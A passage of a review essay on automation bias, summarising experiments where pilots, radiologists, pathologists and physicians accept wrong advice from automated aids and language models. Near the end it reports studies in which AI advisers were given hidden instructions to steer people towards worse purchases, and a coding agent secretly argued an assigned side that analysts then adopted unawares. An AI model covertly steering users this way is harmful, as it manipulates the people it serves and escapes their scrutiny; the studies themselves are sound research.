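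Researchers also tried making people answerable for their decisions, with mixed results. In an experiment with students that Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu describe, participants who were accountable for accuracy or for their overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds. They also checked the instruments more often and were no slower to respond. In the 1998 experiment with airline pilots, the experimenters told some pilots that their use of the automation would be monitored and that they would have to justify it in an interview afterwards. They told the others that the data-collection computer had broken down, and turned off the monitors at the observation station to make this convincing.

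Promising the pilots an interview had no significant effect. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots in either group who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. But this finding came only from a later analysis, and careful people may both feel more accountable and check more. Perhaps the promise had no effect because professional pilots already feel responsible for their aircraft. Physicians already answer for the messages they sign, so reminding them of this would probably produce a result closer to the pilots' than the students'.

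### Trust and attention

The students underestimated their aid, and the pilots said a fire message was not enough. These findings fit poorly with the common view that people accept wrong suggestions because they trust the machine too much. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) instead treats automation bias and complacency, the failure to monitor a system, as overlapping results of how people direct their attention. On this account, an operator with several tasks gives less attention to whatever the automation seems to be handling, and so may not be looking when it fails, even with a sensible opinion of its reliability.

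The account fits the 1993 experiments well, since people detected failures easily once they had nothing else to do. It also helps explain why a second crew member who had multiplication problems to solve did not help. In Aviation Today, Skitka suggested other possible causes that are social, including the tendency to work less hard in a group and to defer to authority, with the computer treated as a teammate or a superior. The students' comments about off-loading responsibility fit those explanations at least as well. The magazine added self-doubt, since a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that the computer has information they lack.

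Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Skitka's results are consistent with the first conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate. They do not support the stronger claim that training has no effect, because a drop from 3.8 errors to 2.6 would be well worth having in a hospital.

A recent US Army experiment tested trust more directly. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours, manage four simulated tasks at once. Each task had automation that was 70% or 90% reliable, depending on the trial. The aviators could switch it on at any time, and a prompt to do so appeared when their performance on a task dropped below a threshold. The researchers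 called following this prompt "compliance".

The aviators' workload predicted whether they complied with a prompt, but their general willingness to trust technology and the trust they reported after each trial did not. On average they rated their workload at 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't. Compliance here means accepting an offer of help, not accepting a wrong answer, and it was often a good idea. Task scores were about one point higher for each additional 10% of use.

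The aviators used the automation about equally often whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. A log of their use would have shown when they were busy but little about which system was better. However, the experiment was small and each trial lasted about five minutes, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust or reliability. The researchers also did not assign a workload to each prompt, and prompts appeared only when performance was slipping, so the link between workload and compliance may have more than one cause.

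### Prescribing alerts and heart traces

The method transfers easily to medicine, with a simulated patient record in place of the gauges and a wrong alert in place of the false fire message. In electronic prescribing, software checks an order as the clinician enters it and warns of problems such as a dangerous interaction between two drugs. An experimenter can make it warn of an interaction that does not exist or omit a warning it should give. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link et al., 2023), an article on AI for infectious disease specialists, cites a study of this kind in which erroneous alerts increased prescribing errors overall.

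A wrong prescribing alert may be harder to resist than a wrong instruction in the student experiments. The students could check the instruction against a gauge on the same screen, which the experimenters had told them was always accurate. A prescriber who doubts an alert may have to open a drug reference or search the patient's record, and the answer may still depend on the patient's kidney function.

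Computer-read electrocardiograms provide an example from actual patient care. The machine records the heart's electrical activity and suggests a diagnosis, and a clinician is supposed to confirm it. In a study that Schwartz and colleagues cite, the computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or prevent blood clots. If both figures are shares of all the wrong readings, about two in five of the accepted errors led to unnecessary treatment.

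On this evidence the clinicians caught three-quarters of the computer's errors, much better than the students, the airline pilots, or the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' experiment with heart traces. The tasks, people and errors all differed, so we can't use these figures to rank the groups, but they show that an organisation cannot take *b* from someone else's study. Suppose a hospital sees 80% acceptance and knows that its clinicians accept 95% of correct suggestions. The Rogan–Gladen formula puts the tool's accuracy at 79% if *b* is 25%, and at 50% if *b* is 65%, the rate among the students.

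### How often the failures happen

The main limitation of a simulator is that it cannot reproduce how often automation fails in service. Skitka's students encountered 12 failures in just over an hour of simulated flying. No airline would keep a warning system that unreliable, but a realistic failure rate would make the experiment impractical. If an aid failed once in a thousand events, each student would need to complete about 12,000 events to encounter 12 failures.

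Whether an aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. In the student experiment, the aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on the events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 51 points on those it got wrong or missed. If people kept behaving the same way, and failures were split evenly between wrong and missed events, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on about 20% of events. At the experiment's 12% failure rate, it prevented, on balance, five errors per hundred events. At 1%, it would prevent about 12. These figures are rough, partly because Skitka counted any button press, even of the wrong button, as noticing an unannounced event.

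Operators may behave differently at work than in these experiments, and it is hard to tell whether they would check more or less. Parasuraman and colleagues saw complacency set in within about 20 minutes, which suggests that operators who have gone months without seeing a failure could be less watchful than any experimental group. But nobody in a simulator can be hurt, so participants may check less than they would with passengers on board or a patient waiting.

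## Experiments with wrong AI suggestions in radiology and pathology

Unlike Skitka's students, who had reliable gauges, a radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a mammogram often has only the mammogram to check, and it may be ambiguous. Two experiments with wrong advice under these conditions produced very different headline results, though participants may have accepted wrong suggestions about equally often in both. In one, inexperienced radiologists misgraded four in five of the mammograms on which the AI was wrong. In the other, participants switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one about once in 440 readings.

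### A simulated AI for mammograms

Radiologists grade mammograms using the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Category 1 means there is nothing to report, 2 means a benign finding, 3 a probably benign finding, 4 a suspicious finding, and 5 a finding that is very likely cancer. Women in categories 1 and 2 usually return to routine screening, those in category 3 have another scan within months, and those in categories 4 and 5 have a biopsy. Mistaking a 4 for a 3 can therefore delay a cancer diagnosis, while mixing up 1 and 2 does no harm.

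In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what appeared to be an AI system. The suggestions were correct on the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong on 12 of the remaining 40. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded the mammogram correctly about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

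A radiologist who chose the right category when the AI suggested it had accepted the suggestion, so the right-acceptance rate, *a*, was about 80%. The accuracy figures give only an upper limit on the wrong-acceptance rate, *b*, because a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and still pick another wrong category. That limit is about 80% for the inexperienced radiologists, and 75% and 55% for the two more experienced groups. If the inexperienced radiologists' actual rate was close to 80%, they accepted correct and wrong suggestions about equally often, and their acceptance rate could not have been used to judge the AI's accuracy.

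Every reading came with a suggestion, so the gap between 80% and 19.8% reflects both the harm from wrong advice and the help from correct advice. Some radiologists would have chosen the wrong category on their own.

The simulated error rate makes it even harder to apply the result to a hospital. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the inexperienced radiologists would get about 62% of mammograms right overall. If 2% were wrong and they behaved the same way, they would get about 79% right, though they might check less if errors were that rare. The researchers also chose which mammograms would get wrong suggestions, whereas a real system's mistakes are often on images that people find hard too. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes simulated reading experiments as a "signal", a source of hypotheses for better studies to test.

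*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, with and without an AI's markings. Where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings on their own and in only 7 of 30 with the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The groups were tiny, but the wrong advice clearly changed some readers' answers.

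Readers also miss more when the AI misses something. The AuntMinnie trade-press report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which median sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Readers looked at these cases less often and for less time, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view of automation bias as a matter of attention.

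### Explanations and warnings

In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reaches its outputs and making them feel accountable for their decisions. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations and warnings with 92 radiologists. Each radiologist graded both breasts in 15 mammograms, and 8 of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong, mostly by one category.

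In the first of two studies, one group saw only the suggestions. Another could also open a heatmap of suspicious areas, and a third had the heatmap plus details such as the shape and density of a mass. In the second study, everyone had all the explanations, but three groups first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both, and a fourth watched no video.

Correct and incorrect suggestions alike strongly influenced the radiologists' decisions in both studies, and neither the explanations nor the videos changed this much. The warning video seems to have helped less than Skitka's training, probably because learning how to avoid particular errors is more useful than hearing that AI has pitfalls.

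It is not so surprising that heatmaps failed to help, because a heatmap shows where the AI found something suspicious, but the radiologist still has to decide whether the AI was right. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues note that the heatmap for a wrong suggestion may even draw attention away from the area that matters. However, this was a pilot study with about 13 radiologists in each of seven groups, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. A senior radiologist had also drawn the heatmaps by hand, so they weren't real explanations.

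### Residents and written cases

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional breast cases written by ChatGPT. Two radiologists had checked the cases and settled the right answers. For each case, a resident randomly saw either an AI estimate of the cancer risk that fitted the case or one that differed from that estimate by 33 to 80 percentage points. Correct and wrong advice therefore came with the same cases, so the wrong advice could not have fallen on harder ones by chance.

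The table gives the share of cases in which residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

| Residents and cases | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early-stage, malignant cases | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Advanced, malignant cases | 88.0% | 96.0% |

The advanced residents followed at most 11% of the wrong advice on what to do next. The upper limit for Dratsch's very experienced radiologists was 55%, so greater experience cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the residents read written descriptions instead of images. The descriptions named the telling features, so a resident who knew what those features meant could see that the estimate was far off without having to find them first. Advanced residents gave the wrong estimates a median confidence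 of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among early-stage residents.

Half of the advice was also wrong, which would make most people wary of it. The training effect was measured in ten residents per group, and the groups may have differed in more than training.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working model and the errors it actually produced. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the model's estimate. They counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing.

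In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert crossed the 25% line to agree with the model, which was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the model's help. With no time limit, their mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. The two results are compatible because moving from 27% to 23% can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, while moving from 80% to 60% may correct a large error without crossing the line.

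Rosbach and colleagues report 38 reversals out of 560, or about 7%, as the rate of automation bias. Some of these reversals would probably have happened anyway, since an expert who estimates 27% one day may estimate 23% two weeks later. The experiment can't show how many, because no group made a second estimate without the model.

The experts had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. Harmful reversals were equally common with and without the time limit, at 19 out of 280 each. The average error in those reversals was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. However, the 8.4-point difference could easily be chance, because there were only 19 reversals in each condition and their errors varied widely, giving a standard error of about 6 points.

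The evidence is firmer that experts relied more on the model under time pressure. Their reliance averaged 0.54 with the time limit and 0.48 without it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the model's estimate) to 1 (adopting it). A log that records only whether people accepted a suggestion would not show this partial influence.

### A model that was rarely wrong

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, present PulmoFoundation, a model that reads digitised slides of lung tissue. In a randomised crossover trial, eight pathologists diagnosed the same 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once with the model's answer on screen and once without. Half of the pathologists had the model's help first. The correct diagnoses came from final pathology results, including special stains. Accuracy rose from 83.2% without the model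 to 91.7% with it.

The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. In 12 of these, a pathologist who was right without the model gave its wrong answer when assisted. In 473 other readings, the model was correct and a pathologist who was wrong without it was right when assisted.

The paper's figures are enough to complete the acceptance equation. Pathologists' final diagnoses matched 4,800 of the model's 5,144 correct answers, so *a* was 93.3%. They also matched 93 of its 120 wrong answers, so *b* was 77.5%, close to the upper limit for Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists. Guo and colleagues highlight this rate and attribute the low overall harm to the model's accuracy.

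The pathologists' review did little to filter out errors. The answers they accepted were correct 98.1% of the time, compared with 97.7% for all the answers they saw. They rejected 371 answers, 344 of which were correct. If they had accepted every answer, their accuracy would have been 97.7% instead of 91.7%.

The trial took place at the hospital that had supplied much of the data for developing the model, so a hospital shouldn't take the result as advice to accept every AI suggestion. On a related task, telling primary lung cancers from metastases in surgical specimens, the model scored 0.99 at that hospital and 0.90 and 0.87 at two others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

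The 77.5% also overstates how much the model misled pathologists, because they had been wrong without its help in 86 of the 120 readings. Three of the four tasks had only two possible answers, so a pathologist's wrong answer always matched the model's wrong answer. In these tasks, pathologists gave the model's wrong answer in 39 of 64 readings without seeing it and in 45 of 64 after seeing it.

The estimate of *b* is also less precise than it would be with 120 independent readings, because the readings came from just 15 cases, each read by eight pathologists. The rate ranged from 46% for telling primary from metastatic tumours in biopsies to 92% for distinguishing two types of lung cancer, and each of these figures is based on only three cases with wrong AI suggestions.

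All 15 cases were in the third on which the model was least confident, but the pathologists didn't see its confidence. Showing it, as Dratsch suggested, could have helped them choose which cases to check more carefully. They would still have had to find 15 errors among 242 cases, and the model's average stated confidence in that third was 89%, which a busy pathologist might find reassuring.

### Why the results differ

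The choice of denominator alone can make the PulmoFoundation result look harmless or alarming.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All readings in which a wrong answer replaced a correct one | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |
| Wrong answers from the model that had this effect | 12 of 120 | 10% |
| Correct unaided diagnoses lost when the model was wrong | 12 of 34 | 35% |
| Wrong answers that the final diagnosis matched (*b*) | 93 of 120 | 77.5% |

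The 7% from Rosbach and colleagues is based on the first of these denominators, so the comparable figure for PulmoFoundation is 0.2%, about thirty times lower. Much of that gap probably reflects how often the models were wrong. Rosbach and colleagues say that about half of their model's readings were highly accurate and the rest had substantial errors, but they don't say how many were on the wrong side of the 25% cutoff. If the readings for five of the 20 images were, the experts would have seen 140 wrong suggestions, and the 38 reversals would be 27% of them, less than three times PulmoFoundation's 10%.

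Task difficulty could account for much of the rest. Wrong advice can only turn a correct judgment into an error if the person would have been correct without it, and PulmoFoundation was wrong mostly on cases that the pathologists also got wrong. Thirteen of its 15 errors were on the third of cases that they found hardest without help. An experimenter can plant errors on images that most radiologists would read correctly, so the wrong advice can change far more correct judgments. Planted errors may therefore exaggerate the harm from a real system. But they may also be easier to reject than a real system's errors, because an arbitrary wrong category is less convincing than one that the image makes plausible.

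People may also read images differently when they know they are in an experiment. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of screening mammograms that contained far more cancers than usual. Without AI, they caught many more of the cancers than the radiologists who had originally screened the women, but also raised many more false alarms. Trials that follow women through ordinary screening avoid this problem.

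The order in which readers see the image and the advice could also matter. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite research on older detection software in which a poor system reduced radiologists' performance when its output was available from the start. In the PulmoFoundation trial, the model's answer was on screen while the pathologists examined the slides. Their unaided diagnoses, made four weeks before or after, gave the researchers a baseline, but the pathologists didn't have to commit to an answer just before seeing the model's.

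*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing commitment. Ten residents graded mammograms alone and, four weeks later, saw their own grades together with a commercial AI's output. They changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%). Their sensitivity for findings that experts placed in category 4 or 5 rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, so they accepted at least some useful advice. However, nobody took a second look without the AI, and a second look might have changed some grades by itself. Seeing their earlier answer may also encourage people to keep it, right or wrong, so judging first could lower both *a* and *b*.

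## Experiments with plausible wrong advice from language models

The AI systems in the radiology and pathology experiments gave a category, a percentage or a diagnosis. A language model can give the same diagnosis with a paragraph of reasons and a reference to a guideline. A physician could check the answer by working through the case or reading the guideline, but judging it by how it sounds is much quicker.

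Judging advice by its clarity, confidence and citations works reasonably well with people. A colleague who writes clearly and confidently about a rare skin disease and cites a guideline usually knows something about the disease, because it is hard to write that way without knowing. Language models can write just as clearly when they are wrong, so their fluency and confident tone are much weaker evidence. A citation is better evidence if the source supports the answer, but checking that requires reading the source.

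*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) suggests that people need less certainty to commit to an answer when a fluent one is already in front of them. In the acceptance equation, plausibility raises *b* and probably *a* as well, so the acceptance rate goes up while accuracy stays the same.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

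Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant called CORA that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and displays the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, all but three past residency, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first chose an answer alone. Then they saw CORA's answer and its sources, marked whether each source supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. The researchers did not mention in the invitation that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

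Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing CORA's advice and abandoned 23 correct ones. Only one of the 46 physicians did worse with CORA than without it. The published counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians, like the pathologists in Guo and colleagues' study, would have scored higher by accepting all of its advice.

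Chanda and colleagues measured separately how physicians handled good and bad advice from CORA. *Relative AI reliance* is how often physicians adopted CORA's answer when they were wrong at first and CORA was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they kept their own answer when they were right at first and CORA was wrong. A perfect user of advice would score 100% on both.

The physicians scored 64.3% and 64.6%. They therefore gave up 35% of their correct answers when CORA was wrong, about the same proportion as in the PulmoFoundation trial. But both measures depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one source supported CORA's answer.

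| Decisions | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted the correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were more willing to change their minds when a source seemed to support CORA's answer, whether or not the answer was right. Without apparent support, they adopted 34% of CORA's correct answers and gave up their own correct answer in 8% of the cases where CORA was wrong, a gap of 26 points. With apparent support, the figures were 77% and 65%, a gap of 12 points. Apparent support was associated with more acceptance but less ability to tell good advice from bad.

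On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw a supporting source and 65.8% of the time otherwise, so a physician who follows well-supported answers will do well on average. But a few wrong answers also look well supported, and a hospital relies on the physician to catch those.

The evidence on wrong advice comes from only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% figure runs from 17% to 53%. The difference from 92% is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is less clear. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and those already partly persuaded may have read a vague passage as support. Hard questions could also have both made physicians hesitant and led to ambiguous passages.

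No one in the study saw CORA's answers without sources or took a second look without CORA. In six of the 23 harmful changes, the physician abandoned a correct answer that CORA had also given, so the advice can't explain every change of mind. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair correct and wrong answers with sources that support them, only match the topic, or contradict them. They also cite earlier research in which even random citations raised people's stated trust in a model's answers. Citations therefore probably have some effect of their own, though that research measured stated trust rather than changes in diagnosis.

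### Errors planted in written advice

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional references. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive the model's recommendations unaltered and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

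Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from, giving credit for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the errors, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for physicians, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

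The course clearly did not make the physicians immune to wrong advice. But all of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any inaccurate information would have this effect. They have a point, because the trial compared wrong AI advice only with correct AI advice. The 14-point difference combines the harm from the errors with the loss of useful help on the same three cases, and the source of the advice may not have contributed to either.

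A group with no advice would separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of the help that correct advice gives. Another group would need to receive the same wrong recommendations, word for word, as the opinion of a senior colleague, to show whether it matters that the advice came from an AI. If those physicians did just as badly, the trial would be evidence about plausible errors in general and not about automation bias. This makes little difference to a hospital interpreting its acceptance rate, since *b* is high either way. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because a warning about AI won't help much if physicians would believe the same advice from a colleague.

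Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested a situation very close to the invented case of the wrong dose. They gave 20 primary care physicians a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the wrong reply unedited.

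In roughly a quarter of cases, a physician edited the draft but left the error in. An edit can be as small as a changed greeting, which is easily mistaken for a sign of careful review. Software that counts only unedited drafts as accepted would put *b* at about 40%, even though about 67% of the errors remained in replies to patients.

Edits can also understate disagreement. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that drafts reports for analysts who investigate security alerts. Analysts who deleted its recommendation still reused a median of 94.2% of the draft, compared with 97.2% among those who kept the recommendation. A measure of how much text survived would barely reflect the first group's rejection of the companion's conclusion. In both settings, the decision that matters may be a single line in a long document.

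### Answers in place of "I don't know"

Operators who are unsure can sometimes decline to decide, for example by ordering another test or asking a colleague. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, Marcoccia and colleagues examined whether people still decline when an AI gives them an answer. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. They chose these questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

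In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. The AI sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. Participants then declined 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% with it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, and half of the participants earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

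| Last experiment | "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI advice | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No advice, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI advice, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Participants who saw the advice gave fewer correct answers than those without it, so some must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. They were also much more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants with no money at stake averaged 76 out of 100 with access to the AI and 30 without.

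Financial incentives doubled the share of correct answers among people who saw the advice, which suggests that some of them could recognise a doubtful answer when they had a reason to try. Even so, people who saw the advice would have lost about 6.5 cents per question on average, compared with less than one cent for those without it.

These participants were not necessarily careless. Under the payment rule, answering is better than declining whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and most AI answers that people see in daily life probably have a better chance than that. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions for which the AI's answer would not, and they have not tested whether people also stop declining when the advice is usually right. Newer models often answered most of the film questions correctly, so the results show how people respond to a wrong answer, not how often current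 assistants give one.

The "accept" button does not record this kind of doubt. A physician who knows the dose and one who has no idea but finds the draft convincing both click it. Without the draft, the second physician might have asked a pharmacist.

Asking people afterwards may not reveal the problem either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people preferred a worse option by roughly five to eight times. In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants called one such adviser helpful and 79% said the same of a version with added persuasion tactics, compared with 97.5%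 for a neutral adviser. A company that saw four in five users call its product helpful probably wouldn't suspect that it was steering them towards bad purchases.

### Correct advice that people reject

People also reject good advice, which can make an assistant look worse than it is. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to compare its wings and tail with a guide. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

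Of all the trials analysed, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and rejected correct advice in 44.4%. For the public, the figures were 9.0% and 45.1%. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%.

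The 44.4% probably overstates how much correct advice the cadets rejected. Kahn and colleagues describe the analysis as covering trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the cadets' 516 trials are close to the number of easier trials in which they would have received AI advice, whether or not it contradicted them (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9, or about 524). If the 516 include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would count as rejecting correct advice.

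A rough correction is possible if we assume that the advice was correct in half of the 516 trials and that the cadets were right at first as often as in their practice rounds, 77% of the time. Correct advice would then have contradicted them about 59 times, and they would have rejected it about 30 times. Wrong advice would have contradicted them about 199 times, and they followed it 20 times. On these assumptions, they rejected half of the correct advice that could have helped them and followed a tenth of the wrong advice that could have hurt them. The main finding still holds, but it rests on far fewer decisions.

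The experiment also bears on the objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, because the researchers varied the supposed source of the advice. Cadets changed their answers about as often for the AI as for the human analyst. They responded more to a description of how well tested the source was, switching nearly twice as often when they read that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they read that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration, and in the field it might be. But in the experiment, the researchers set the accuracy of the advice independently of the description, so the cadets were relying on a reassurance that had no bearing on whether the advice was correct.

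Two features of the task probably kept *b* low. The advice was an identification with no argument attached, and on the trials analysed the cadets could see every feature they needed to check it. Neither is true of a physician reading two fluent paragraphs about a drug interaction.

People also reject good advice, which complicates attempts to reduce *b*. CORA's physicians rejected two-thirds of its correct answers when they saw no supporting source and their own initial answer was wrong. A design that makes physicians more suspicious of all advice could lower *a* as much as *b*. Patients would then lose some of the assistant's benefit, and physicians would be no better at spotting its errors.

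### Decisions with no single right answer

In all of these experiments, somebody knew the correct answer. Much professional work also involves choices on which competent people could reasonably disagree, and an assistant has to make suggestions about those too.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports on 20 professionals who used an AI agent to complete a data-science hiring test while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and completed less as a result. A count of accepted work would therefore have favoured the people who checked least. With only 20 participants, who chose how much to delegate, the study can't show that delegation caused the errors, but an examiner can at least identify an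 invalid solution.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied the choices that an examiner could not mark as wrong. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The practitioners worked with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, the company that ran the study. They had to recommend either extending the programme to all the cooperative's farms or ending it.

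The analysts faced four decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and could weight farms equally or by how much they produced. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know it had been assigned a side.

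The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Some of them would have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agent's influence. If the agent settled a share *f* of the decisions and the analysts otherwise chose without regard to its view, they would match it by luck half of the remaining time:

*f* + (1 − *f*)/2 = 0.86

This gives *f* = 0.72, which matches Herdağdelen and colleagues' estimate that the agent's support for an option made an analyst 72 percentage points more likely to choose it.

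KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI site, gives some details of how this happened. In 77% of decisions the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no opinion yet. In 39% they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

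This would not have been apparent from the analysts' own accounts. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Like the airline pilots who "remembered" signs of a fire that had never appeared, they could sincerely give reasons that poorly described how they had decided. A written justification may therefore be weak evidence of independent judgment if the assistant has already supplied the reasons.

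The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. Its indirect effect may have been larger. An exploratory analysis correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations from only the options that the coin flips had assigned to the agent on the four earlier decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

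The analysts also seem to have benefited from using the agent. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. Median working time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The agent seems to have been very good at the parts of the task that have right answers. That is a sensible reason to listen to it, and may be why the analysts also followed it on the parts without right answers.

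The 86% is probably near the high end of what organisations should expect. The researchers had instructed the agent to favour one side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. The participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. The study used only one task, with made-up data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started.

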